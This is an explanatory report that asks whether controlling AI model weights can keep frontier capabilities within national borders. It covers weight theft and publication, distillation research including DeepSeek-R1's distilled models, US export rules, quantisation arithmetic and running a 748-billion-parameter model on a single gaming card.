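# Whether controlling model weights can keep powerful AI inside national borders once models are distilled to consumer hardware

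## What model weights are and how they can leave a country

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has billions of them, and together they determine how it turns a user's text into an answer. They are stored in one or more files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model. Governments that want to keep the most capable AI inside chosen countries can therefore try to guard the files, but a model's abilities can reach another country by several routes, including one that doesn't involve moving the files.

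### Making a model and running it

These models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. A weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. Training sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and requires tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. Developing a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

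Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, is a much smaller job than training it. The weights stay fixed while the computer passes the user's text through the network and produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. RAND (2024), an American research organisation's study of how AI companies could protect their weights, found that someone who already has the weights needs only the computing power for inference and the architecture, meaning the layout of the network. An attacker might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. They don't need the training data, or to repeat the experiments and months of chip time that went into training, because the weights are the result of that work.

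RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At half a cent, $78 million would pay for about 16 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. Both figures are out of date, and frontier training now costs several times as much, but a thief or a foreign government would still want the finished file because it would let them run the model without paying to train it.

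### How much memory the weights need

Whether a given machine can run a model depends first of all on whether the weights fit in its memory. The formula is short:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

"Parameters" here means the weights, and dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision for released models, a model with 32 billion parameters needs 32 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 64 billion bytes, or 64 GB. At 4 bits it needs 32 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 GB. The 16-bit version is too big for a gaming card, but the 4-bit version fits on a good one.

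Real files are close to the size the formula gives, though slightly larger at low precision. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 32.8 billion parameters, according to *Qwen3 32B GGUF* on Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish models. Another download page there, *Qwen3-32B-GGUF*, lists the file at 65.5 GB in 16 bits and 19.8 GB in a popular 4-bit format. The 4-bit file works out at about 4.8 bits per weight because, as Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Memory Calculator* explains, low-bit formats also store scaling factors and may keep some of the weights at higher precision. A running model also needs memory for the conversation, so the formula gives a minimum. For a smaller Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, Raschka puts this extra memory at about 4.8 GB for a text of some 25,000 words.

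Going from 16 bits to 4 is an example of quantisation, which means storing weights with fewer bits each so that the same model needs less memory. The stored numbers become coarser, and the model may lose some accuracy. In practice the loss is often small. *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs* (2025), a test of a 30-billion-parameter model on one gaming card, credits the common methods with a four- to eightfold saving at little cost in performance, and favours 5 or 6 bits for many cards with 24 to 48 GB of memory. For consumer devices more broadly, *Automated Tensor Scheduling for Hybrid CPU-GPU LLM Inference on Consumer Devices* (2026) gives 4 bits as a common choice. (Consumer hardware, here, is anything a private person can buy: a PC with one gaming card, a high-memory desktop or a small server.)

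A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Its designers divide much of the network into blocks called "experts", and a routing mechanism picks a few of them for each token. This saves a lot of calculation but very little memory, because the next token may need different experts. One model in Google's Gemma 4 family uses only 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters per token, but the computer has to hold all 26 billion in memory to run it at full speed. Google estimates that this model takes 14.4 GB at 4 bits per parameter, not far below the 17.5 GB for another model in the family that uses all of its 31 billion parameters for every token. Software can leave part of a model in a PC's ordinary memory or on disk and fetch it when needed, but the model may then run much more slowly.

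Training a model takes far more memory than running it, because the computer must store several extra numbers for each weight while adjusting it. Sebastian Raschka notes that Adam, a widely used adjustment procedure, commonly stores two 32-bit numbers per weight. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these two numbers alone take 256 GB on top of the weights. So a person can often run a model at home that they could never have trained there. The memory needed to modify a model is somewhere in between, since lighter methods train only a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged.

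### Open weights, closed weights and distillation

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most releases leave out the training data and the software that produced the model. For the question of borders this hardly matters, because the weights are enough to run a model and to modify it. What matters more is that release goes in one direction only. An owner can open a closed model at any time, but cannot close an open one, and after release the developer can no longer see who is using the model or for what. (The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so its account of the drawbacks does not come from opponents of the practice.)

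Users can reach a closed-weight model only through servers run by its owner or by a company that hosts it for the owner. They send a request through an app or an API (a channel for other programs) and get an answer back. Some owners also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose) without giving them the weights. The owner can refuse a customer, keep records of use, change the model or switch it off, but loses these powers over any copy of the weights that someone downloads.

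Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. Leading companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation can also need little data. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art teacher, though the students in such cases have already been through expensive training. According to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, in the newsletter Interconnects, the word originally referred to a stricter method that needs the probabilities a teacher assigns to its possible outputs, and closed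 models do not reveal enough for that. The article adds that a student's developer still has to pay for a good deal of training, particularly where the student improves by practising on its own attempts, because another model's answers cannot replace that practice.

### Three routes across a border

The simplest way to move a model out of a country is to copy its weights file. The owner may do this openly by installing the model in a data centre abroad, or an employee or outside attacker may steal it. Frontier weights can run to terabytes, which RAND considers an advantage for defenders, who can watch for very large transfers or limit them. Without such controls, a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer a terabyte in a little over two hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes security as uneven across the industry and possibly inadequate against the most sophisticated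 attackers, although it identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025.

An owner can also publish the weights, which makes them available in every country with an internet connection. Hosting sites can later remove the model, which hinders casual users, but a determined person can look for a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere.

The remaining route is distillation, in which a student model learns from the original model's outputs. Unlike copying and publishing, distillation leaves the original weights where they are. Only questions and answers cross the border, and the student ends up with its own weights, which may be far fewer and arranged in a different architecture. Securing the weight file therefore does not prevent distillation. To prevent it, the owner has to control who can query the model, how many queries they can make and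 how much the answers reveal, without driving away paying customers.

The routes can also be used in sequence. A company could distil a closed foreign model and publish the student. Someone in a third country could then quantise the student and run it on a gaming graphics card. That person would have some of the teacher's abilities on their own hardware, even though the teacher's weights had never left its owner's servers.

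### Exports and residency

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. § 734.13*), an export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States by any means, so sending a file abroad counts as much as carrying a disk. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and lawyers call this a deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues the licences, treats it as an export to the person's country or countries of nationality. According to BIS's *What is a deemed export?*, US citizens, permanent residents and people with certain protected status do not count as foreign for this purpose. A company can therefore need a licence to show controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office.

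US export controls generally don't cover technology and software that are already public, a rule known as the publication exclusion. The law therefore treats copying a file very differently from publishing it, even though both move the same file. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, the first US limits on exporting weights also exempted open-weight models. Those limits were part of a January 2025 rule that the next administration soon decided to scrap.

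A residency rule is a legal requirement that data, or the system that processes it, stay in a given territory. It does not restrict where the model used for the processing comes from.

### Four separate questions

People who argue about whether a country can "keep" its AI often mean different things. One question is whether the country can keep the weights inside its borders. That depends on whether the owner can protect the weights from theft and whether the owner is willing to keep them unpublished. A government may have to deal with both, and they are different problems.

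A country can keep a model's weights inside its borders and still lose some of the model's abilities, because distillation can reproduce them in another model without moving the weights file. Whether a country can contain the abilities is also harder to judge than whether it can contain the weights. A stolen copy does everything the original does, but a distilled "student" model may match its teacher on a mathematics test and fall well short on long, practical tasks, so a country may be able to contain some abilities and not others.

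The usual measure of delay is the lag, the time between a frontier model reaching some score and a given class of models matching it. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated that in late 2025 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Models small enough for home use have their own lag, which can change independently. A control that only lengthens the lag may still be worth having if the government needs the time for a specific purpose, such as fixing software flaws before attackers can find them.

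The last question is whom the controls are meant to stop. A state can employ skilled hackers and pay for a data centre to run whatever they steal. A company also has engineers and servers, but it may have foreign customers and assets that a court can reach. Private individuals mostly depend on what others publish and on the computers they own. By the memory formula, a trillion-parameter model needs 500 GB even at 4 bits, while a 32-billion-parameter student needs 16 GB at the same precision. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and modifying them takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

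## What distillation passed on in DeepSeek-R1's small models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 336 GB even at 4 bits each. DeepSeek also released six much smaller models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Most of them fit on a gaming graphics card.

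DeepSeek owned the teacher model and chose to publish the students, so this distillation had the owner's consent. DeepSeek also described its method and tested the teacher and students on the same problems. The results therefore give a fairly direct measure of how much ability can pass, through text alone, from a very large model to one small enough to run on a home computer.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

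*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes how to transfer what a large, slow network has learned to a small, fast one. It points out that the small probabilities a trained network gives to each wrong answer are informative. A network may almost never mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. A small network that copies these relative probabilities learns something about how the large one generalises.

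A network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of option i = exp(logit of i ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(logit ÷ T) over all options

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a language model gives three possible next words the logits 6, 4 and 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. At T = 4 they are about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15. The higher temperature keeps the ranking the same but gives the third word enough probability to affect the student's training, which it barely does at T = 1.

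The student computes its own probabilities at the same temperature, and training reduces the cross-entropy between the two sets. To get the cross-entropy, one multiplies each teacher probability by the logarithm of the student's probability for the same word, adds up the results and reverses the sign. With the T = 4 figures above, a student that gives each word one third scores 1.10. A student that matches the teacher exactly scores 0.99, the lowest possible value. Where the right answer is known, Hinton and his co-authors added a second term with a smaller weight:

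loss = w × T² × (cross-entropy with the teacher's softened probabilities) + (1 − w) × (cross-entropy with the correct answer at T = 1)

A higher temperature reduces the first term's effect on the weights by a factor of roughly T², and multiplying that term by T² offsets the reduction. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on images of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. In a second test, the small network's training images included no 3s. Correcting a single number in that network, its bias against answering "3", let it recognise 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The large network's probabilities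 for images of other digits had carried enough information about what a 3 looks like.

A language model makes this kind of choice at every token, from a vocabulary of many thousands. A developer using the original method therefore needs the teacher's probabilities at every position in the text, which a closed model's customers usually can't get.

### Training on written answers

DeepSeek used the cruder method, which doesn't require the teacher's probabilities. At each position in an answer, the student learns to predict the token the teacher wrote. In the example above, the target would be the first word about 88 times in 100 and the third about 6 times in 1,000, so the student would need a great many answers to learn a ranking that the probabilities give at once. But anyone who can read the teacher's answers can use this method, and the two models don't need the same vocabulary.

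*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists 804,745 training samples: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in programming, about 20,500 in science and logic, and 177,812 on general subjects such as writing and factual questions. For the reasoning samples, DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 answer each question several times, kept only the correct answers, and removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. For the general samples, it reused some of the training data of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model built on the same base as R1.

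The samples average 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens, over 3,000 times as many. At about four characters per token, the set would be roughly 17 GB of plain text, about a quarter of the size of a 32-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits. Someone monitoring a network for terabyte-sized transfers, as RAND suggests for protecting weights, would be unlikely to notice a transfer this small. DeepSeek reported using 5,000 chip-hours to create the data, which would cost only $10,000 at its assumed rental price.

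The students started as six published models, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from the Llama family of the American company Meta. DeepSeek made two or three passes through the data with each. It did not follow this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights by rewarding correct answers to practice problems, although it expected that doing so would raise their scores substantially.

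The table gives the scores Guo and colleagues reported, next to the minimum memory each model needs at 4 bits per weight. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench and Codeforces test competitive programming. The first three scores are percentages of problems solved, averaged over many single attempts, and the Codeforces score is a rating like those in chess. GPT-4o was a leading OpenAI model of 2024 that did not reason at length before answering.

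| Model | Memory at 4 bits | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 0.75 GB | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 3.5 GB | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 4 GB | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 7 GB | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 16 GB | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
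| Distilled Llama 70B | 35 GB | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 336 GB | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | not public | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth of the teacher's parameters but scored only about 7 to 9 points lower on the three percentage tests. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but much lower on the science questions and LiveCodeBench. The starting model also mattered. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored slightly lower on AIME than the largest Qwen student, despite having more than twice as many parameters.

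I would not read the table as a measure of general ability, though.

About three quarters of the training samples, and most of the tests, were mathematics or programming. Guo and colleagues tested R1 itself on obscure facts and on repairing real software, but did not report scores on those tests for the distilled models.

### Distillation compared with practice

To test whether the students could have reached these scores without a teacher, DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The resulting model solved 47.0% of the AIME 2024 problems, against 72.6% for the distilled version. It scored 40.2 against 57.2 on LiveCodeBench, and 55.0 against 62.1 on the science questions.

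Practice did even less for smaller models in DeepSeek's early experiments. A 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model showed no meaningful improvement on AIME, and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. (A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics went better and reached 22.3%.)

The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning and data at $294,000, on top of the much larger cost of the base model. A developer who can use another company's teacher pays none of this. But Guo and colleagues concluded that going beyond the existing frontier may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. On that view, distillation helps a follower catch up cheaply but not take the lead.

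### Why the 2023 result was different

Two years earlier, the evidence had pointed the other way. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

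But on standard tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitators did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse, however much broad imitation data the researchers added. Using a larger base model helped far more than adding data. The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. In one example, an imitator's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

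R1's students improved on hard tests with checkable answers, so they had clearly learned more than style. The most likely reason is that they trained on R1's reasoning traces. A typical ChatGPT answer from 2023 gave a conclusion and perhaps a short explanation, while the calculation behind it stayed inside the network. An R1 sample includes the attempts, checks and corrections, which the student learns to imitate. The student can then work through new problems the same way, and each written step gives a small network more computation to work with. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

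DeepSeek's data was also almost 30 times larger, DeepSeek had removed wrong answers from the reasoning samples, and the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 bases were much stronger than the models of early 2023. R1's students differed from the earlier imitators in all these ways at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The results are also consistent with the finding by Gudibande and colleagues in 2023 that imitation could work on a narrow task. Training on about 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs brought a student close to ChatGPT's accuracy on one type of factual question. Mathematics and programming are broader than that, but still much narrower than the full range of what a chatbot does.

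If the traces matter this much, the owner of a closed model has a reason to hide them and show only the final answer. But a model working as an agent, which carries out a task over many steps using software tools, still has to reveal its actions. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) describes student models trained on records of such actions from a closed teacher with hidden reasoning. For one of its two test environments, the data came from only 270 runs of the teacher, containing 4,218 turns.

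### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

It seems natural that the best available teacher would produce the best student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested this at Apple with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and found that it holds only up to a point. They measured each model by its loss, meaning its average error in predicting real text, and fitted a formula with this structure:

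student's loss = teacher's loss + (difficulty of imitating this teacher) × (shortfall from the student's limited size and data)

The student's shortfall against the teacher shrinks as the student gets more parameters or training tokens, so a very large student with unlimited data would match the teacher's loss. The difficulty of learning from the teacher depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could have achieved by ordinary training. A better teacher has a lower loss but is harder to learn from. Once the teacher is far enough ahead, the added difficulty outweighs the benefit of its lower loss and the student gets worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. The formula predicted the students' losses to within about 1%.

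Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the student is trained with less than a threshold amount of data or computing power. The threshold rises with the student's size, and above it ordinary training does at least as well. A foreign developer with access to someone else's model already has a teacher, so distillation helps it most when it is short of computing power. US chip controls are meant to create that shortage for Chinese companies.

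These experiments used English web text and the teacher's full probabilities. The exact thresholds may not carry over to reasoning traces, but a similar gap appears there. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), small students can learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long, elaborate reasoning. Even a correct solution can be of little use to a student that can't continue it. To test a particular match between teacher and student, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes giving the student the first part of a correct solution and seeing how often it can finish.

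So a frontier model's outputs may be hard to distil directly into a model small enough to run on a gaming card. A developer might get round this by distilling into a mid-sized model first, or by selecting shorter solutions to train on, but either would take extra work.

### Letting the teacher mark the student's own attempts

A student trained on a teacher's text sees only the teacher's steps, so when it makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation its training never covered, and one mistake can lead to another. On-policy distillation deals with this by training the student on text it has written itself. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token in the attempt. Training then makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

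*Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) gives the signal for each token as

signal = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

The teacher in the earlier example gives three words probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. Suppose a student gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The signal is about −4.4 if the student writes the third word, which pushes it strongly away from that word, and about +1.1 if it writes the first. Averaged over the student's own writing, this procedure reduces the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, weighted by what the student tends to write. The student has to be fairly capable from the start, or its attempts will contain little that the teacher can usefully score.

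The method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. An ordinary customer of a closed model can't get these, but anyone with an open-weight model and enough hardware can compute them. Publishing the weights therefore gives outsiders a better way to train student models than selling access does.

Developers also use the method to combine several specialist models. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi and Peking University, trained separate copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning in mathematics, instruction-following and software engineering. Each copy then scored the student model's attempts in its own field. In every field, the resulting model closed 91 to 95% of the gap between the starting model and the specialist. Training on the specialists' written answers worked just as well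 for instruction-following, but closed only 65% of the gap in software engineering. Xiaomi has used the same procedure for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model.

Using a foreign teacher in this way can also make the student worse. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen3 model from a different starting point, the student's score on the 2026 AIME fell to 51.6%, below the 54.5% it had before any distillation. In another version of the training, it fell to 0.4%. The larger model's probabilities were too different from the student's for the marking to help.

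That is only one experiment with one outside teacher, and training on written answers doesn't seem to have the same problem, since DeepSeek successfully trained models from two other companies on R1's answers. The two methods can also be used in sequence. Ma and colleagues first trained their starting model partly on text from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and then used their own specialist models as teachers.

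### Facts and long tasks

Small distilled models seem to lose factual knowledge more easily than reasoning. The R1 results offer some evidence of this in their scores for two OpenAI models, o1 and the smaller o1-mini. On AIME 2024, a math competition, o1 scored 79.2 and o1-mini scored 63.6. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, o1 scored 47.0 and o1-mini only 7.0. OpenAI has not said how it made o1-mini, so this is evidence about small models in general more than about distillation.

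Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, isolated the effect of the training method by teaching models invented facts and an invented skill. The facts were random number tables, which a model can only memorise, and the skill was combining known facts in the right order. They trained some teacher models on extra facts and others on the extra skill. After on-policy distillation, students used the skill correctly on 79.1% of problems with an unfamiliar structure, but recalled only 13.1% of the new facts. Results were similar with real questions. The student of a teacher that knew 84.6% of a set of facts from 2026 knew 9.6% of them after distillation, slightly fewer than before, while the student of a mathematics teacher improved from 17.4% to 23.9%.

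This happens because the method weights errors by the student's probabilities. A student model that hasn't learned a fact almost never generates it, so the teacher's feedback almost never reinforces it. Tang and Yang switched to the forward KL divergence, which weights errors by the teacher's probabilities. Recall of the invented facts rose from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another.

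A developer can therefore pass on facts by distillation, but has to choose a suitable method and cover the facts in the data. Even then, *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) found that forward KL distillation slowed the learning of facts in a student that had already been through most of its training. The student had already learned the facts on which the teacher was confident, and the teacher's predictions on the rest were vague. Using the teacher only where it was confident, and ordinary text elsewhere, kept about 97% of the factual recall of ordinary training and raised reasoning scores by more than 60%.

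A small model that can search the web needs to store fewer facts, but searching takes many steps, and small students also struggle with multi-step tasks. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on its search sessions. In the paper's example, the teacher makes steady progress while the student gets stuck and keeps sending similar, useless queries.

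*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested whether the student loses ability because its early mistakes take it into situations that the teacher can't handle either. It let the teacher take over where the two models disagreed most, and found that the teacher could still finish the task. The problem was that the teacher scores one token at a time, so a student can put off the decisive step while writing tokens that each look reasonable. If this is right, better training methods should recover some of the lost ability without a larger student.

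*Slow-Fast Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Capability Preservation* (2026) reports that a student model's general abilities decline as training with several teachers moves it away from its starting point.

Ma and colleagues got the best result on long tasks among these studies, closing 95% of the gap in software engineering, where a model must find and fix faults in real programs over as many as 50 turns. But their specialists were the same size as the student, so it remains uncertain how much of this kind of skill a model that fits on a gaming graphics card can learn from one with twenty times as many parameters.

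## Running a 748-billion-parameter model on one gaming card

Someone who wants a large model's abilities at home can try to run the model itself instead of a smaller one distilled from it. On 3 December 2026, Axel Labs, which is developing a private AI assistant for machines that people own, published a film of such an attempt. The company's *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) describes running an open-weight model with 748 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 has, on a computer with one working graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card with 24 GB of memory.

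By the memory formula, 748 billion parameters take 748 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 1,496 billion bytes, or 1,496 GB, at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits they take 374 GB, which is still more than fifteen times what the card can hold. Quantisation alone can't make the model fit, because the card has room for only about a quarter of a bit per weight. Most of the model therefore has to be stored off the card while it runs.

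### The machine and its speed

Axel Labs ran the model on a small server with a gaming card in it. Most of the weights were in the computer's main memory. The software used 468.1 GiB (about 503 GB) of main memory, and nearly all of the memory on the card. An ordinary gaming PC has only a fraction of that much main memory. The processor was an AMD EPYC 9534, which is made for servers. The machine also had three more graphics cards, but they were idle during the filmed run.

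"Unmodified" in the title means that Axel Labs used DeepSeek's files as released, without compressing them further. It checked all 52 files against published checksums. They total 510.3 GB, an average of about 5.5 bits per weight, because DeepSeek had already stored much of the model at 4 bits.

In the filmed run, the model wrote the code for an animated drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. It began after 4.5 seconds and produced 6,862 tokens at an average of 79 per second. On 18 shorter writing and programming requests, the average was 43 tokens per second, or about 32 words, which is much faster than people read. In a third test, the model had to find three values hidden in an artificial engineering log of 127,993 tokens. It returned all three correctly but took 197 seconds to start answering.

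Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026), a summary on a Japanese site about running models at home, notes that Axel Labs gave no price or power consumption, did not compare its software with other programs, and did not test several requests at once. Axel Labs also did not provide the software, so outsiders can check the speed calculations but can't repeat the test.

They can run the same model in other ways, though. *Lawyer's $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s* (Downing, 2026) describes a private machine that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at up to 184 tokens per second on programming tasks. The V100 is an old data-centre card, so this isn't a gaming PC either, but one person bought and runs it. DeepSeek offers the weights for download under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them.

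It is harder to say how close the model comes to the frontier. DeepSeek claims in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), that the model matches closed frontier models on the vast majority of benchmarks and can complete over 95% of real-world tasks. The second claim is hard to test because there is no agreed list of real-world tasks. DeepSeek also acknowledges gaps on scientific agent tasks that require expert knowledge and on work with images.

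### Keeping most of the weights off the card

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. If it used all of them, it would be almost unusable on such a machine. Its main network has 552 billion parameters, of which it uses 16 billion for each token it generates and 8 billion for each token of the user's input. The other 196 billion parameters are in a lookup table that DeepSeek calls Engram.

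Offloading means keeping part of a model outside the graphics card. Usually the card holds the parts that every token needs, along with the memory of the conversation, and the experts, which most tokens skip, stay in ordinary memory. When the routing mechanism picks an expert, the main processor can do that expert's calculations, or the computer can copy the expert's weights to the card. Either way, the computer has to read expert weights from memory again for nearly every token, so output speed depends heavily on how fast it can read that memory.

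DeepSeek's model uses 16 billion parameters per token, so at 4 bits each, the machine must read 8 GB per token. A model that used all 748 billion would require reading 374 GB per token, about 47 times as much. If reading speed is the limit, a machine that generates 43 tokens per second with DeepSeek's model would generate less than one per second with a model that used every parameter.

Speculative decoding can further reduce the amount of weight data read per token. A small module predicts the next several tokens, and the full model checks them in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. DeepSeek trained such a module for this model. The module is right more often when the text is predictable, which may be why the model generated the code for the drawing almost twice as fast as the shorter answers.

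The model reads even less from the lookup table than from the experts. For each run of up to four tokens, it fetches only a few rows. The table can therefore stay on a solid-state disk, which is much slower than memory but much cheaper. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a guide from a company that makes compressed versions of open-weight models, puts the table's size at 111 to 203 GB, depending on precision. With the table on disk, the best version of the model needs about 315 GB of memory instead of more than 500 GB.

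Moving the experts themselves to slower storage slows the model much more. *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* (Downing, 2026) describes a home-built server that runs Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at 3.11 tokens per second. The builder used Optane modules, which fit into memory slots but are slower than normal memory, and raised the speed by 41% by moving nearly half of the model into a faster area. At 3.11 tokens per second, the 8,793 tokens that DeepSeek-R1 averaged per competition problem would take 47 minutes, compared with less than three and a half minutes on Axel Labs' machine, which runs at 43 tokens per second.

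In many models, a long conversation would soon fill a gaming card's memory. DeepSeek reduced the memory needed to 890 bytes per token, plus a small fixed amount for the most recent text. A conversation of a million tokens needs less than 1 GB, whereas the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needs almost 5 GB for about 25,000 words. DeepSeek did this mainly to cut its own data centre costs, but it also helps home users.

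### How quantisation stores a weight

To quantise a group of weights, a program turns each one into a small whole number and stores a single scale factor for the group:

stored number = weight ÷ scale, rounded to the nearest whole number

restored weight = stored number × scale

Four bits can represent sixteen values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.12, −0.53 and 0.70. The program can set the scale by dividing the largest weight by the largest available number, which gives 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1. Dividing the weights by 0.1 gives 1.2, −5.3 and 7, which round to 1, −5 and 7. When the model runs, the computer multiplies these numbers by 0.1 to get 0.1, −0.5 and 0.7. The errors are 0.02, 0.03 and zero, and the error for any weight in this range is at most half the scale, or 0.05.

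With 8 bits, the whole numbers run up to 127, so the scale falls to about 0.0055 and the largest possible error is about 0.003. Two bits allow only four values. If the program uses three of them, −1, 0 and 1, the scale is 0.7 and the same weights come back as 0, −0.7 and 0.7. The model keeps the signs of the larger weights but very little information about their sizes.

One unusually large weight can make the rest of its group less accurate. If the group above also contained a weight of 7.0, the scale would rise to 1.0 and the original three weights would be rounded to 0, −1 and 1. Programs therefore divide the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scale, so an outlier affects only the weights in its block. Smaller blocks are more accurate but need more scales. If each scale takes 16 bits, a block of 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight, while a block of 16 adds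 a full bit.

Both block sizes are in use for DeepSeek models. FriendliAI, a company that hosts models, lists a version of the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its experts rounded to 4-bit whole numbers in groups of 128. According to Helix, a software company, DeepSeek uses one scale for every 16 values in V4.1's conversation memory. For expert weights, DeepSeek itself uses MXFP4, a 4-bit format that shares an 8-bit scale among 32 weights, for a total of 4.25 bits per weight. The format's sixteen values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie.

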